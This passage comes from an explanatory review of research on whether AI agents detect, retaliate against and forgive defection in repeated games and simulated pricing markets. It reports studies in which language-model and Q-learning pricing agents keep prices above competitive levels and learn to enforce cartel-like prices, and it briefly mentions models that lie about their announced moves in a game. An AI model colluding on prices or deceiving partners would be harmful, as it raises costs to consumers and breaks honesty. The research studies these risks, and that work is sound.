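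Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, took another approach with three models of that period, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. They scored five traits in games of 100 rounds:

| Trait | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nice | Whether the player avoids being the first to defect |
| Retaliatory | The share of unprovoked defections that the player answers at once with a defection |
| Forgiving | Forgiven defections, set against the times the partner defected, came back to cooperation and met another defection |
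| Troublemaking | How often the player defects right after the partner cooperated |
| Emulative | How often the player copies the partner's last move |

Here, the retaliation score no longer determines the forgiveness score. The forgiveness score falls when a player defects against a partner that has gone back to cooperating, so grim trigger scores low and tit-for-tat scores high, although both are fully retaliatory. That same defection also raises grim trigger's troublemaking score, because the partner cooperated in the previous round. Fontana and colleagues' findings that Llama 3 was troublemaking and that it rarely forgave are therefore partly based on the same moves.

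The paper's main result is that the models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. Unlike tit-for-tat, no model was nice, retaliatory and forgiving at once in any setting. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving when the partner cooperated more than half the time, while Llama 3 rarely forgave any partner that sometimes defected.

Fontana and colleagues also estimated which known strategies best explained the moves, using a method similar to the one Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber used on students. Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger throughout, and a rough calculation supports this. Against a partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, a grim-trigger player meets its first defection after about ten rounds and defects for the other ninety. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds against every partner that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds against the partner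 that never did. A player that was only greedy would have defected against that partner too.

The partners in this study chose their moves at random, with a fixed chance of cooperating. Unlike a partner that always defects, a random partner sometimes cooperates again after defecting, which gives the model many chances to forgive. But it does so by chance, not to make peace, and punishing it has no effect on what it does next. A model that realised this would have no reason to retaliate or forgive, and good reason to defect. Low forgiveness against a random partner might therefore reflect a good understanding of the game.

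### What else changes the scores

The players know that round 10 is the last, which affects both of Affonso's numbers. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of its ninth rounds and in none of its tenth rounds, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of its tenth rounds. A player that reciprocated perfectly until round 10 and then always defected would score 89 per cent after cooperation instead of 100, even against a partner that never defected. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8 per cent) and Gemini 3 Pro (77.5 per cent) may therefore come from this last move rather than from how the models react to their partners.

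An uncertain ending avoids this problem and lets researchers vary how much the future matters. With Axelrod's payoffs, Friedman's condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments meet this condition when the chance of a match ending after each round is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2 per cent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96 per cent. GPT-4o mini therefore cooperated even though no threat of later punishment could have made steady cooperation worthwhile. Its leniency score in that tournament, 17 per cent, rests on about six decisions, and it has no score for the round after it alone had defected, because no match lasted long enough.

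The amount of game history in the prompt also affects how at least some models play. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2, playing against a partner that always defects, switched to defection after five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole history, it soon began to cooperate more again, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. Scoring only rounds 50 to 100 of the whole-history version would have made Llama 2 look extraordinarily lenient. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it favoured positive-sounding choices and had trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved the same with short and long histories.

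When the prompt shows only a short history, forgiveness is hard to distinguish from missing information. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a price-undercutting game called the traveller's dilemma. In the repeated version, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and the prompt showed only the last three rounds. By the fourth round after a defection, the prompt no longer shows it. A model that starts cooperating at that point may have forgiven its partner, or it may be cooperating only because the defection is no longer in the prompt. Matches also last only five rounds on average, which leaves little time for a defection, a punishment and a return to cooperation. Changing the window to two or four rounds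 made little difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

They record how often each model cooperates depending on what its co-players did in the last round, and describe this as an approximate guide to whether the models exploit, forgive or start out nice. Like Affonso's, this measure splits the rounds only by the co-players' moves, so it also combines leniency after a betrayal with offers of peace after mutual defection.

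Unlike the other tests, CoopEval also had the same models play each dilemma only once. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.07 in the single games and 0.59 in the repeated ones. All the newer models defected almost every time in the single games. Their cooperation in repeated play therefore depends on there being a next round, as one would expect if they feared retaliation or hoped for reward. The comparison doesn't show which of these explains the cooperation, or whether any of the models would have carried out a punishment.

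The wording of the prompt may also affect the scores. Singh and colleagues told their models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to "pick either cooperate or defect". A model trained on decades of writing about that game may reproduce the strategies that writing recommends. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, which makes the scores more stable but doesn't rule out this effect. Akata and colleagues used neutral letters for the moves, but one sentence about mistakes still changed GPT-4 from unforgiving to forgiving.

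Researchers could calculate a proper forgiveness score from existing data. Affonso has published the moves in every round, and several of the fixed strategies in that study return to cooperation after defecting. Researchers would find the sequences where the partner defected, the model defected in response and the partner then cooperated, and count how often the model cooperated next. There should be plenty of cases for the cheaper models. There may be fewer for Claude Opus 4.6, which punished its partner about 171 times across all the cooperation games. Some of those punishments couldn't be counted because the partner never stopped defecting.

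## Do any tests measure how well AI agents detect hidden defection?

Most tests of AI agents, like Affonso's, show the model what its partner did, so they can't measure how well it detects cheating. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models announce whether they will order a cheap or an expensive meal and may then do the opposite. After each round, the prompt lists what every agent promised, ordered and earned, so the agents can see who lied before they rate one another's trustworthiness. Pricing tests usually show agents what the others did, too. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), each agent sees the prices that all the firms charged.

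Other tests hide some information but show the players' moves. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model sees every past move and has to work out its opponent's strategy. *SODE* (2026) compares how often an agent cooperates with generous partners and with extortionate ones, which are built to take more than their share. A model could do well on both tests and still be unable to tell a rival's secret discount from a month of poor sales. In the "deception detection" section of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the researchers' own software, rather than an AI agent, flags agents that contribute much less or more than they promised.

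### Flipped moves, false reports and hidden moves

Researchers can add uncertainty to a game in three ways, only two of which make a price cut hard to detect. Suppose firm A in the pricing game intends to keep its price high.

- **Flipped move:** A's software posts the low price by mistake. Firm B sees the low price correctly and earns only 2, but doesn't know whether A meant it.
- **False report:** A posts the high price, but B's data service reports a low one. B still earns 10.
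- **Hidden move:** B gets no report of A's price. It sees only its own sales, which may be down because demand is weak.

When the computer flips some moves, B knows that A's price was low but not whether A meant to cut it. If the computer flips one move in ten, B sees a low price 90 per cent of the time when A meant to cut and 10 per cent of the time when A didn't, so a low price gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of A having meant to cut.

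A false report won't mislead a firm that can work out its rival's price from its own payoff. The four payoffs in the pricing game all differ, so a firm that kept its price high and earned 10 knows that its rival did the same, whatever the data service reported. The experimenter therefore has to hide or blur the payoffs, as Aoyagi and Fréchette did by not telling their students what they had earned until the game was over. None of the experiments with AI agents described below uses false reports.

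### Mistakes and changes of strategy

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain English, instead of playing the game themselves. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into Python programs. For each of three kinds of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and in some matches the computer flipped each move with a probability of 10 per cent.

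The table gives the average points per round when two cooperative strategies met. (The last column is a second set of payoffs, which evidently comes from the noisy matches.)

| Author of the strategies | What the prompt contained | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | The rules of the game | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o | The rules, then a round of self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
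| ChatGPT-4o | A story, such as a trade negotiation, then the rules | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The rules of the game | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The rules, then a round of self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A story, then the rules | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two players that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 at this error rate, so the mistakes alone lower scores very little. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Claude's strategies scored below 2.25 unless the model had started from a story, so many mistakes must have led to long runs of retaliation. Willis and colleagues observe that the cooperative strategies broadly follow tit-for-tat, and that Claude's often compare the two players' running totals. A single flipped move puts one player 5 points ahead, and a strategy that reacts to being behind might prolong the retaliation.

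These payoffs still don't measure detection. Every program had an accurate record of its partner's moves, and a program that forgave some defections at random could earn as much as one that used the record to identify which defections were mistakes.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses a stag hunt, a game in which joining the hunt is worthwhile only if enough others join. It inverts some agents' choices, shows everyone the inverted choices and calculates payoffs from them. It compares the agents' confidence with what the group then achieved, and finds that some models stayed confident even when their confidence matched the results less well. This tests whether an agent can predict the group's success, which is a different skill from judging whether a particular partner cheated.

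Singh and colleagues tried to time how fast a player reacts to a change. They replaced the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game and counted the rounds the player needed to "recover". The best model took 3.7 rounds on average and ten human participants took 5.4. (The paper's abstract and results say that the model adapted faster than people, and its introduction says the opposite.)

The models had the full record of play, so they did not have to infer any moves. Recovery time is also a doubtful measure of detection. Singh and colleagues report recovery times of 2.1 rounds for the model and 3.2 for people against opponents that never changed strategy, so there was no change to detect. When an opponent switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation rate immediately fell by about 20 per cent, then slowly rose again. A quick return to cooperation with a partner that now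 defects would be leniency or a failure to learn. The initial drop is better evidence that the models detected a change.

### Pricing agents that cannot see their rival's prices

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired two copies of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, as competing sellers and told both to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95. When both could see each other's past prices, they settled at an average of $1.80, 22 per cent above the Nash price of $1.47. When one could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average was about $1.57, or 7 per cent above the Nash price. Each average comes from ten runs.

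Keppo and colleagues had predicted the direction of this change from a model of "monitoring precision", written ρ, which is the probability that a seller detects its rival's price cut. This is the earlier two-signal model without false alarms, and every bad signal starts a permanent price war. With Friedman's symbols, a seller has no reason to cut its price if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

The ρ in this condition is the rival's, because a seller considering cheating cares whether its rival will notice. With the profits of the pricing game, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ), which is the earlier formula without false alarms. When one seller has poor data, the better-informed seller therefore has more reason to cheat. The run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail fits this, since the agent with full data undercut the other, at $1.55 to $1.60.

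The size of the effect is harder to explain by detection. With the experiment's demand formula, the $1.80 price and a discount factor of 0.95, the model shows that a permanent price war would deter even the most profitable price cut if the rival detected just one cut in fifty. So the model predicts a lower price only if the agent with less data detected almost no cuts.

That agent had good evidence available, because demand in this market has no random element. If it kept its price at $1.60 and its rival cut its price from $1.65 to $1.55, the agent's sales would fall by about 17 per cent, and only the rival's price cut could have caused the fall. The agent didn't know the demand formula, but it could have learned this from its own records.

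Its written reasoning suggests another explanation. In an early round it wrote that it had no data on its rival's current price, chose "a cautious approach" and left its own price unchanged. It also didn't respond when the other agent tried higher prices. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when the rival is inviting it to raise its own, so these two agents may never have reached a high price that either could undercut. The 7 per cent figure could reflect a failure to coordinate, to notice price cuts or to punish them. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify how the agents collude, and they measure prices because high prices are what harm consumers.

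Another problem with judging collusion by prices is that sellers can earn more at a lower price if they were charging more than a monopolist would. This probably happened in a check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in a market where the monopoly price is about 31 per cent above the Nash price. Limiting one agent's data reduced the average price from 57 to 42 per cent above the Nash price, over five runs each. By the experiment's demand formula, two sellers would each earn about 0.24 per period at the higher average price and 0.32 at the lower one, so the pair with less data probably made more money.

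### What pricing agents do with less information

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, limited what both agents in a pair could see. At first, the agents posted a price every period and saw a full record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. They scored close to 1 on an index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did replacing the full record with a summary of how well each price had sold. Doing both lowered it further, and it fell to 0.13 when the agents also assigned probabilities to a range of prices and revised them only every 50 periods.

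One sentence in the paper seems to contradict this, because it links the low-price setups with "rival price visibility". But the agents in those setups did not see rival prices, and in the step-by-step comparison, prices were clearly lower when rival prices were hidden. Each step had only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

Bichler and colleagues also examined the notes that the agents kept for themselves. When agents had full records and could see rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes used language about the opponent, such as avoiding a price war, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when agents had summaries and rival prices were hidden. Such notes may not show how a model arrived at its price, but they suggest that agents without rival prices mostly weren't looking for cheating, so their low prices can't show whether they would have been good at detecting it.

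In other experiments, the two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one got all the customers. Hiding prices conceals little in this setup, because a seller with no sales knows that its rival was cheaper, and a seller with half the sales knows that the prices were equal. In one run with visible prices, one agent charged the highest possible price, 0.36, in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival undercut it slightly in a third of them and took every customer each time. The first agent saw every cut but never responded. In a run where the undercutting agent could not see its rival's price, the average price was 0.26, still far above the cost of 0.10. Both results come from single runs, but the first shows that high prices don't necessarily mean that agents are acting on what they detect.

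The market formulas in both studies contain no noise, so weak demand never hides a price cut. *Position* (2026) added noise to demand. With random variation of 15, 35 and 50 per cent, the agents' profit gain was 0.48, 0.45 and 0.46, compared with 0.44 without noise. This is evidence about detection only if the agents could not see one another's prices, because an agent that can see prices does not need to infer a price cut from demand. The agents might also sustain these profits without any monitoring. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that sellers who ignore competitors' prices when they estimate demand may reach collusive prices.

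### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Economists studied noise with simpler software before language models could set prices. Much of this work uses Q-learning, in which a program keeps updating its estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. Calvano and colleagues (2021) had two such programs choose output in a market with random demand, much like Green and Porter's firms. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the programs' behaviour as collusive and similar to what earlier work had found. This result shows that random demand did not prevent collusion, but not how often the programs mistook weak demand for cheating.

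Such a mistake seems to occur in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025). When both Q-learning programs can see changes in demand, they lower their prices in booms and keep them relatively high in slumps. When only one can see the changes, the other responds to its boom-time prices as if they were deviations. Price wars follow, and prices end up low in both booms and slumps. The program without demand data sees its rival's price correctly but has no data on the reason for it, so this is closer to a flipped move than to a hidden one.

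In financial markets, similar profits can arise with and without punishment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied trading programs that hold private information about an asset and learn by trial and error. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), these programs sustained collusion through threats of punishment only when prices did not reflect information too efficiently and the gap between informed and uninformed traders was not too large. They could also earn collusive profits because they shared a learning bias that made them react too little to their information. This worked even in efficient markets and doesn't require a trader to detect anything.

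*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) varies noise directly. Two learning programs each sell shares, and each one's sales push the price down for both. With almost no noise, the programs more easily found selling plans that cost both of them less than the Nash equilibrium would. The paper explains this by saying that a program can then separate the effect of its own trades from the other's. This is plausible, but the evidence is trading costs, which don't directly show whether the programs separated the two effects.

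### A detector with known errors

A study from before the era of language models came closest to measuring detection. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built agents that decide whether to cooperate based only on their own past rewards. In one of their games, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and swim across the lake, where they mature and are worth 3. An agent cooperates by leaving the young fish for its partner and defects by catching everything.

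Peysakhovich and Lerer trained a cooperative and a selfish way of playing. They then simulated many games between two cooperators, and many between a cooperator and a defector, to estimate how many points an agent could expect to have at each moment with each kind of partner. They used these totals to calculate a threshold. The agent plays cooperatively while its score is above the threshold and selfishly while it is below.

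Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that setting the threshold means choosing between false alarms and missed defectors. In their example, they based it on the lowest tenth of scores in games between cooperators, then moved it slightly towards the average score against a defector. At a given moment, roughly one honest partner in ten would therefore look like a defector. Most games between cooperators stayed above the threshold, and most games against defectors soon fell below it.

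They also showed that this detector fails when the signal is poorer. In a version of the video game Pong, an agent gains 1 point when it scores and its partner loses 2. In a riskier version, the partner loses 2/p points with probability p, so the average loss is the same but losses are rarer and larger. If p is 0.1, the partner still has a 59 per cent chance of having lost nothing after the agent has scored five times. In short games of this kind, defectors could exploit agents that judged a partner only by the rewards they received, but not agents that judged a partner's actions by their expected effects.

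Peysakhovich and Lerer knew which partners were defecting and used this to check their detector's accuracy. But they had designed the detector and set its threshold using simulated games, so their results don't show how well a language model would detect defection if it had to work out for itself what a suspicious fall in sales looks like.

### What a direct measurement would record

Besides counting missed cuts and false alarms, an experimenter needs to know how informative the signal was. Suppose a seller's sales average 100 if its rival keeps the high price and 85 if the rival cuts, with normal random variation and a standard deviation of 10. The seller could use any of these rules:

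| When the seller suspects a cut | Cuts caught | False alarms in honest periods | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales are below 90 | 69% | 16% | 4.4 |
| Sales are below 80 | 31% | 2% | 13.6 |
| At random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The first two rules use the sales figures equally well and differ only in caution. A score that counted only the cuts caught would rank guessing above the second rule, even though the second rule would suit a patient cartel best. An agent that caught 50 per cent of cuts with 16 per cent false alarms could do better with the same figures, because the first rule catches 69 per cent with the same share of false alarms. If a price cut lowered average sales to 70 instead of 85, even the first rule's results would be poor, because a cutoff of 85 would then catch 93 per cent of cuts with 7 per cent false alarms.

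No published test appears to have recorded both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of a language model whose partner's moves were hidden. False alarms come up in an experiment with traders told to punish, which the next section covers. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows how a model processes evidence about a fixed opponent over thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but the model can see the opponent's moves. SODE measures the difference in cooperation with generous and extortionate partners, which resembles the difference between hit and false-alarm rates, but the partners' moves are again visible.

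Keppo and colleagues' experiment would need only a few changes to measure how well an agent detects hidden price cuts. The experimenter would add a known amount of noise to demand, replace the better-informed agent with a script that cuts its price in randomly chosen periods, and ask the other agent after each period how likely a cut was. Asking might make the agent suspicious, so the experimenter should ask a copy of it that takes no further part in the game. The test would also need many periods without a cut, because a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent produces only about four false alarms in 200 such periods.

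The experimenter would record the agent's next price separately from its answer. An agent that puts the chance of a cut at 90 per cent and keeps its price high has detected the cut and chosen not to retaliate. An agent that thinks a cut unlikely but lowers its price anyway may be responding to weak demand.

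## Can AI pricing agents keep prices high without the three parts?

When pricing agents can see each other's prices, detecting a price cut takes no skill. An experimenter can then test retaliation and forgiveness by making one agent cut its price. The best-known such test is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only both firms' prices from the last period. After about a million periods, their prices had settled well above the Nash price.

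Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices soon returned to their earlier level. This seems to show detection, retaliation and forgiveness, and they described the pattern as a reward-punishment scheme. If they are right, the programs had learned to run a cartel without being told to.

### The same reaction to a price rise

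Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment on 1,024 pairs of programs. The Nash price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The pairs settled at 1.78 on average. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30, to about the Nash price. In 1,006 pairs, prices then returned to their earlier pattern, usually within about five periods.

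They also forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, which helps the rival by sending it customers. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction in this market. The programs therefore reacted to a change in the other program's price but hardly distinguished a cut from a rise. The rival was only 1.06 times as likely to lower its price after a cut as after a rise.

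This isn't conclusive, because a rule that punishes every change would also punish cuts, and could deter them. The return to high prices is weak evidence too. With 15 prices for each firm, there are only 225 possible combinations, so two programs that have stopped learning must eventually repeat the same sequence of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the programs' tables with random numbers and found that these pairs also returned to their earlier price after a forced cut in 70 per cent of trials. Trained pairs did so in 99 per cent, and nearly three times as fast.

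In 914 of the trained pairs, every one of the 225 combinations led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider this their pivotal finding, because such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance. But a real punishment scheme can have the same property. Two perfect tit-for-tat players, for example, return to the high price from every starting point, because they punish for one round and then cooperate again. To tell whether a punishment deters price cuts, one has to calculate whether a cut would be profitable.

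### Punished, forgiven and still profitable

In 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent, the firm that was forced to cut its price lost more during the rival's response than it had gained from the cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated what a firm could earn if it knew exactly how its rival would respond to every price and planned accordingly, which was possible because the rival's program was no longer learning. The best plan raised the firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and in all but one pair at least one firm could gain.

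In one version of the pricing game, firm A can lose money from a single price cut but profit from a longer series of cuts. Suppose firm B responds to a cut by charging the low price for one period, then charges the high price for two periods whatever A does.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | A's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A never cuts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| A cuts once, in period 1 | 14 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 56 |
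| A cuts in every period | 14 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 68 |

If an experimenter forced A to cut its price once, B would detect the cut, punish it and then forgive it, and A would lose 4. But B forgives so readily that A does best by cutting all the time. The actual programs may have different weaknesses, and the best plan varies between pairs of programs.

The programs didn't respond well to threats either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each one with a grim-trigger player that started at the high price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it and set off a permanent price war. When they paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The programs had learned to keep prices high with one particular partner. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners, but let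 the programs keep learning. Profits fell sharply, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

A firm would find it hard to earn the 17.5 per cent, because it has no complete copy of its rival's pricing table and would lose money while experimenting with cuts to find the best plan. The figure also comes from programs that trained for a fixed 2 million periods. In five pairs that trained until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues' programs had, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could gain by deviating from the prices it had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this is consistent with their result, because they read that check as covering only one deviation at a time, while their plan allows repeated deviations.

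So the punishments deter a firm that might try a single price cut and then go back to its old behaviour, but not one that can work out its rival's rule.

### A different learning algorithm

Q-learning programs could in principle do better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a grim-trigger rule and a more forgiving one by hand, and both fitted into the same table of 225 combinations. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that Q-learning programs that start close enough to a true punishment equilibrium will stay there with high probability. The proof doesn't show that programs starting from scratch will find such an equilibrium.

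*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. The algorithm uses neural networks to estimate how profitable each price is and to choose the next one. It can pick any price in a range, and it uses what it learns about one price to help estimate the profitability of nearby prices. After 50,000 periods, or about six years if firms change prices hourly, profits in 100 simulated markets averaged about 30 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

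Frick forced each firm in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut lost money in 36 per cent of these tests (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 43 per cent), though the paper's abstract describes this as a share of simulations. When the cut lost money, the rival cut its price for one period, and then both prices rose gradually.

The 36 per cent figure would mean little without those price paths. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41 per cent of cuts were unprofitable. A firm charging the Nash price has nothing to gain from a cut, whether or not its rival would punish it. The test can therefore detect punishment only when prices are high enough for an unpunished cut to be profitable.

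Frick also checked longer deviations. Of the cuts that lost money when made once, 83 per cent still lost money when the firm repeated them for five periods. That is about 30 per cent of all the tests. Frick didn't calculate the best possible plan against each rival, so these firms might still fail Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's stricter test. In most of the other cases, cutting raised the firm's profit over 100 periods, but by a few hundredths of a per cent at most, which a firm could easily miss.

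### Cloning the market

Forced price cuts are harder to interpret when the agents are language models, because their output is partly random. If a rival lowers its price after a cut, it might have done so anyway. Tran and Yu deal with this by copying the whole market just before the cut, including each agent's history and notes, and forcing the cut in only one of the two copies. Both copies get the same random draws in all later periods. The cut is 10 per cent and lasts one period.

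Suppose both firms are charging 1.81, and in the altered copy one firm cuts its price to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period, while the rival in the unaltered copy still charges 1.81, the rival has matched the whole cut. Tran and Yu also compare what the firm that cut its price earns in the two copies over the next few periods, using a discount factor of 0.95.

They checked the method by running the copies without any cut. With models they ran on their own servers, the two copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. With OpenAI's models, which they could reach only over the internet, the figure was 23 to 45 per cent. The lower agreement made those results noisier but didn't bias them.

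A firm would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut out of self-interest alone. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is significantly larger than that and the cut is unprofitable. They don't ask why an agent responded, so one that just copies its rival's price can count as a punisher.

To check that the test could detect punishment, the researchers also ran it on agents known to punish. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut with one period at the Nash price. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut, while Q-learning programs lowered theirs by 1.3 times the cut. The cut lost money in both cases. The test therefore confirms Calvano and colleagues' original observation, but it can't resolve the objection about longer plans because the cut lasts only one period.

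For comparison, Tran and Yu also tested agents that they had told or trained to care only about the current period. These agents have no reason to punish, so a response they also show probably has some other cause.

### Deterred or deterring

The two kinds of trained agent described in the first section earn the same cartel-like profits. Both started as Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. Tran and Yu trained some copies against a tit-for-tat rival and others against a cheat that priced 10 to 25 per cent below the monopoly price in about half of all periods. Then they paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

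| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | twice its cost | twice its cost |
| Profit compared with the Nash level | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Share of a 10% cut matched in the next period | 0% | 100% |
| Share still matched eight periods later | 0% | 77% |
| Share of a 10% rise matched in the next period | 0% | 100% |
| Effect of the cut on the profit of the firm that made it | +0.39 | −0.18 |

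(The last row is in units of one period's profit at the Nash price.)

The first agent had learned that if it cut its price, its tit-for-tat rival would cut too, so it kept its price high. Because that rival never cut first, the agent never had to respond to a cut during training and did not learn to punish one. When it meets a copy of itself, each agent keeps its price high as if the other would punish a cut, even though neither would do so.

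The second agent learned to match price cuts because matching earned it more against a rival that cheated. The rival went back to the monopoly price whether or not the agent responded, so matching only won back some customers temporarily. When two copies of the agent compete, the same habit makes a 10 per cent cut unprofitable, even though nobody trained the agent to enforce a cartel.

Tran and Yu also put an agent trained against tit-for-tat in the same market as one trained against the cheat. Both charged twice their cost, but only the agent trained against the cheat enforced that price. When the agent trained against tit-for-tat was forced to cut its price, the other matched it and the cut lost 0.49. When the agent trained against the cheat was forced to cut, its rival did nothing and the cut gained 0.40.

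The enforcement is weak. A firm gains 0.395 from a 10 per cent price cut and loses 0.434 in the next period, when its rival copies the cut. If the two firms keep copying each other, the cut loses money only when the discount factor is above 0.91. In the first run, cuts of 2 and 5 per cent were profitable even though the rival matched them. A firm choosing its best deviation would make one of those smaller cuts, so this pair isn't in equilibrium either.

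Two of the four pairs that enforced their prices did so only narrowly, and with just nine runs in all, the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. The other five failed in different ways:

- In three pairs, the agents matched a cut but then passed it back and forth, so that the firm that had started it was the cheaper one every other period. The cut paid.
- In one pair, each agent answered the other's low price with an even lower one, until both were selling below cost.
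- In the last pair, an agent would occasionally post its cost for no apparent reason. The other copied it, and prices often stayed there.

All nine agents had performed about equally well against the cheat, so it wasn't clear from their behaviour in training which of them would enforce high prices when playing against a copy of itself.

A price war would have been a better response to the cheat than matching. If the agent answered a cut with a price well below both the Nash price and the cheat's price, the cheat stopped cheating for the next ten periods. None of the language models discovered this without help, because they hardly ever tried it. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten and let the agent learn from the result, it learned to start price wars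 in all four runs. But in three of them, it did so only in situations like those where price wars had been forced, such as early in a session. Only one of the four agents enforced its high price against a 10 per cent cut by a copy of itself.

### Retaliation without high prices

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, matched price cuts without special training. Tran and Yu gave it a long record of past prices, a file for its own notes and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. It matched 101 per cent of a 10 per cent cut, compared with 37 per cent for a firm that cares only about current profit. It didn't do this when they told it only the current period mattered.

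Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In the others, prices settled low, were still falling after 100 periods, ended up above the monopoly price or differed between the two firms. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, which isn't a significant difference. An agent that matches its rival's price will follow it down as readily as it will keep it high, and one of the firms still has to raise the price first. Tran and Yu's estimate of whether the price cut was profitable was also too noisy to be conclusive, so they base their verdict on the size of the response.

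None of the eight other untrained models tested in the pricing game punished price cuts. Some wrote about price wars, in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but never started one. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses.

Poor information can also let agents earn high profits without retaliating. In Tran and Yu's second market, a trading game, two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders for it. Their orders are mixed with other people's random orders, and the price rises with the total. If both traders order less than they would in competition, they get a better price and earn more. A trader cheats by ordering more than its share.

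Tran and Yu told two copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep their orders to 0.35 times the asset's value and to punish a cheat by ordering the full value. When the traders could see each other's orders, they responded clearly when one was forced to cheat. When they saw only the total, they hardly responded, and cheating was profitable. They also ordered a combined 0.97 times the value instead of 0.70 even when neither was forced to cheat, because random orders kept setting off punishments.

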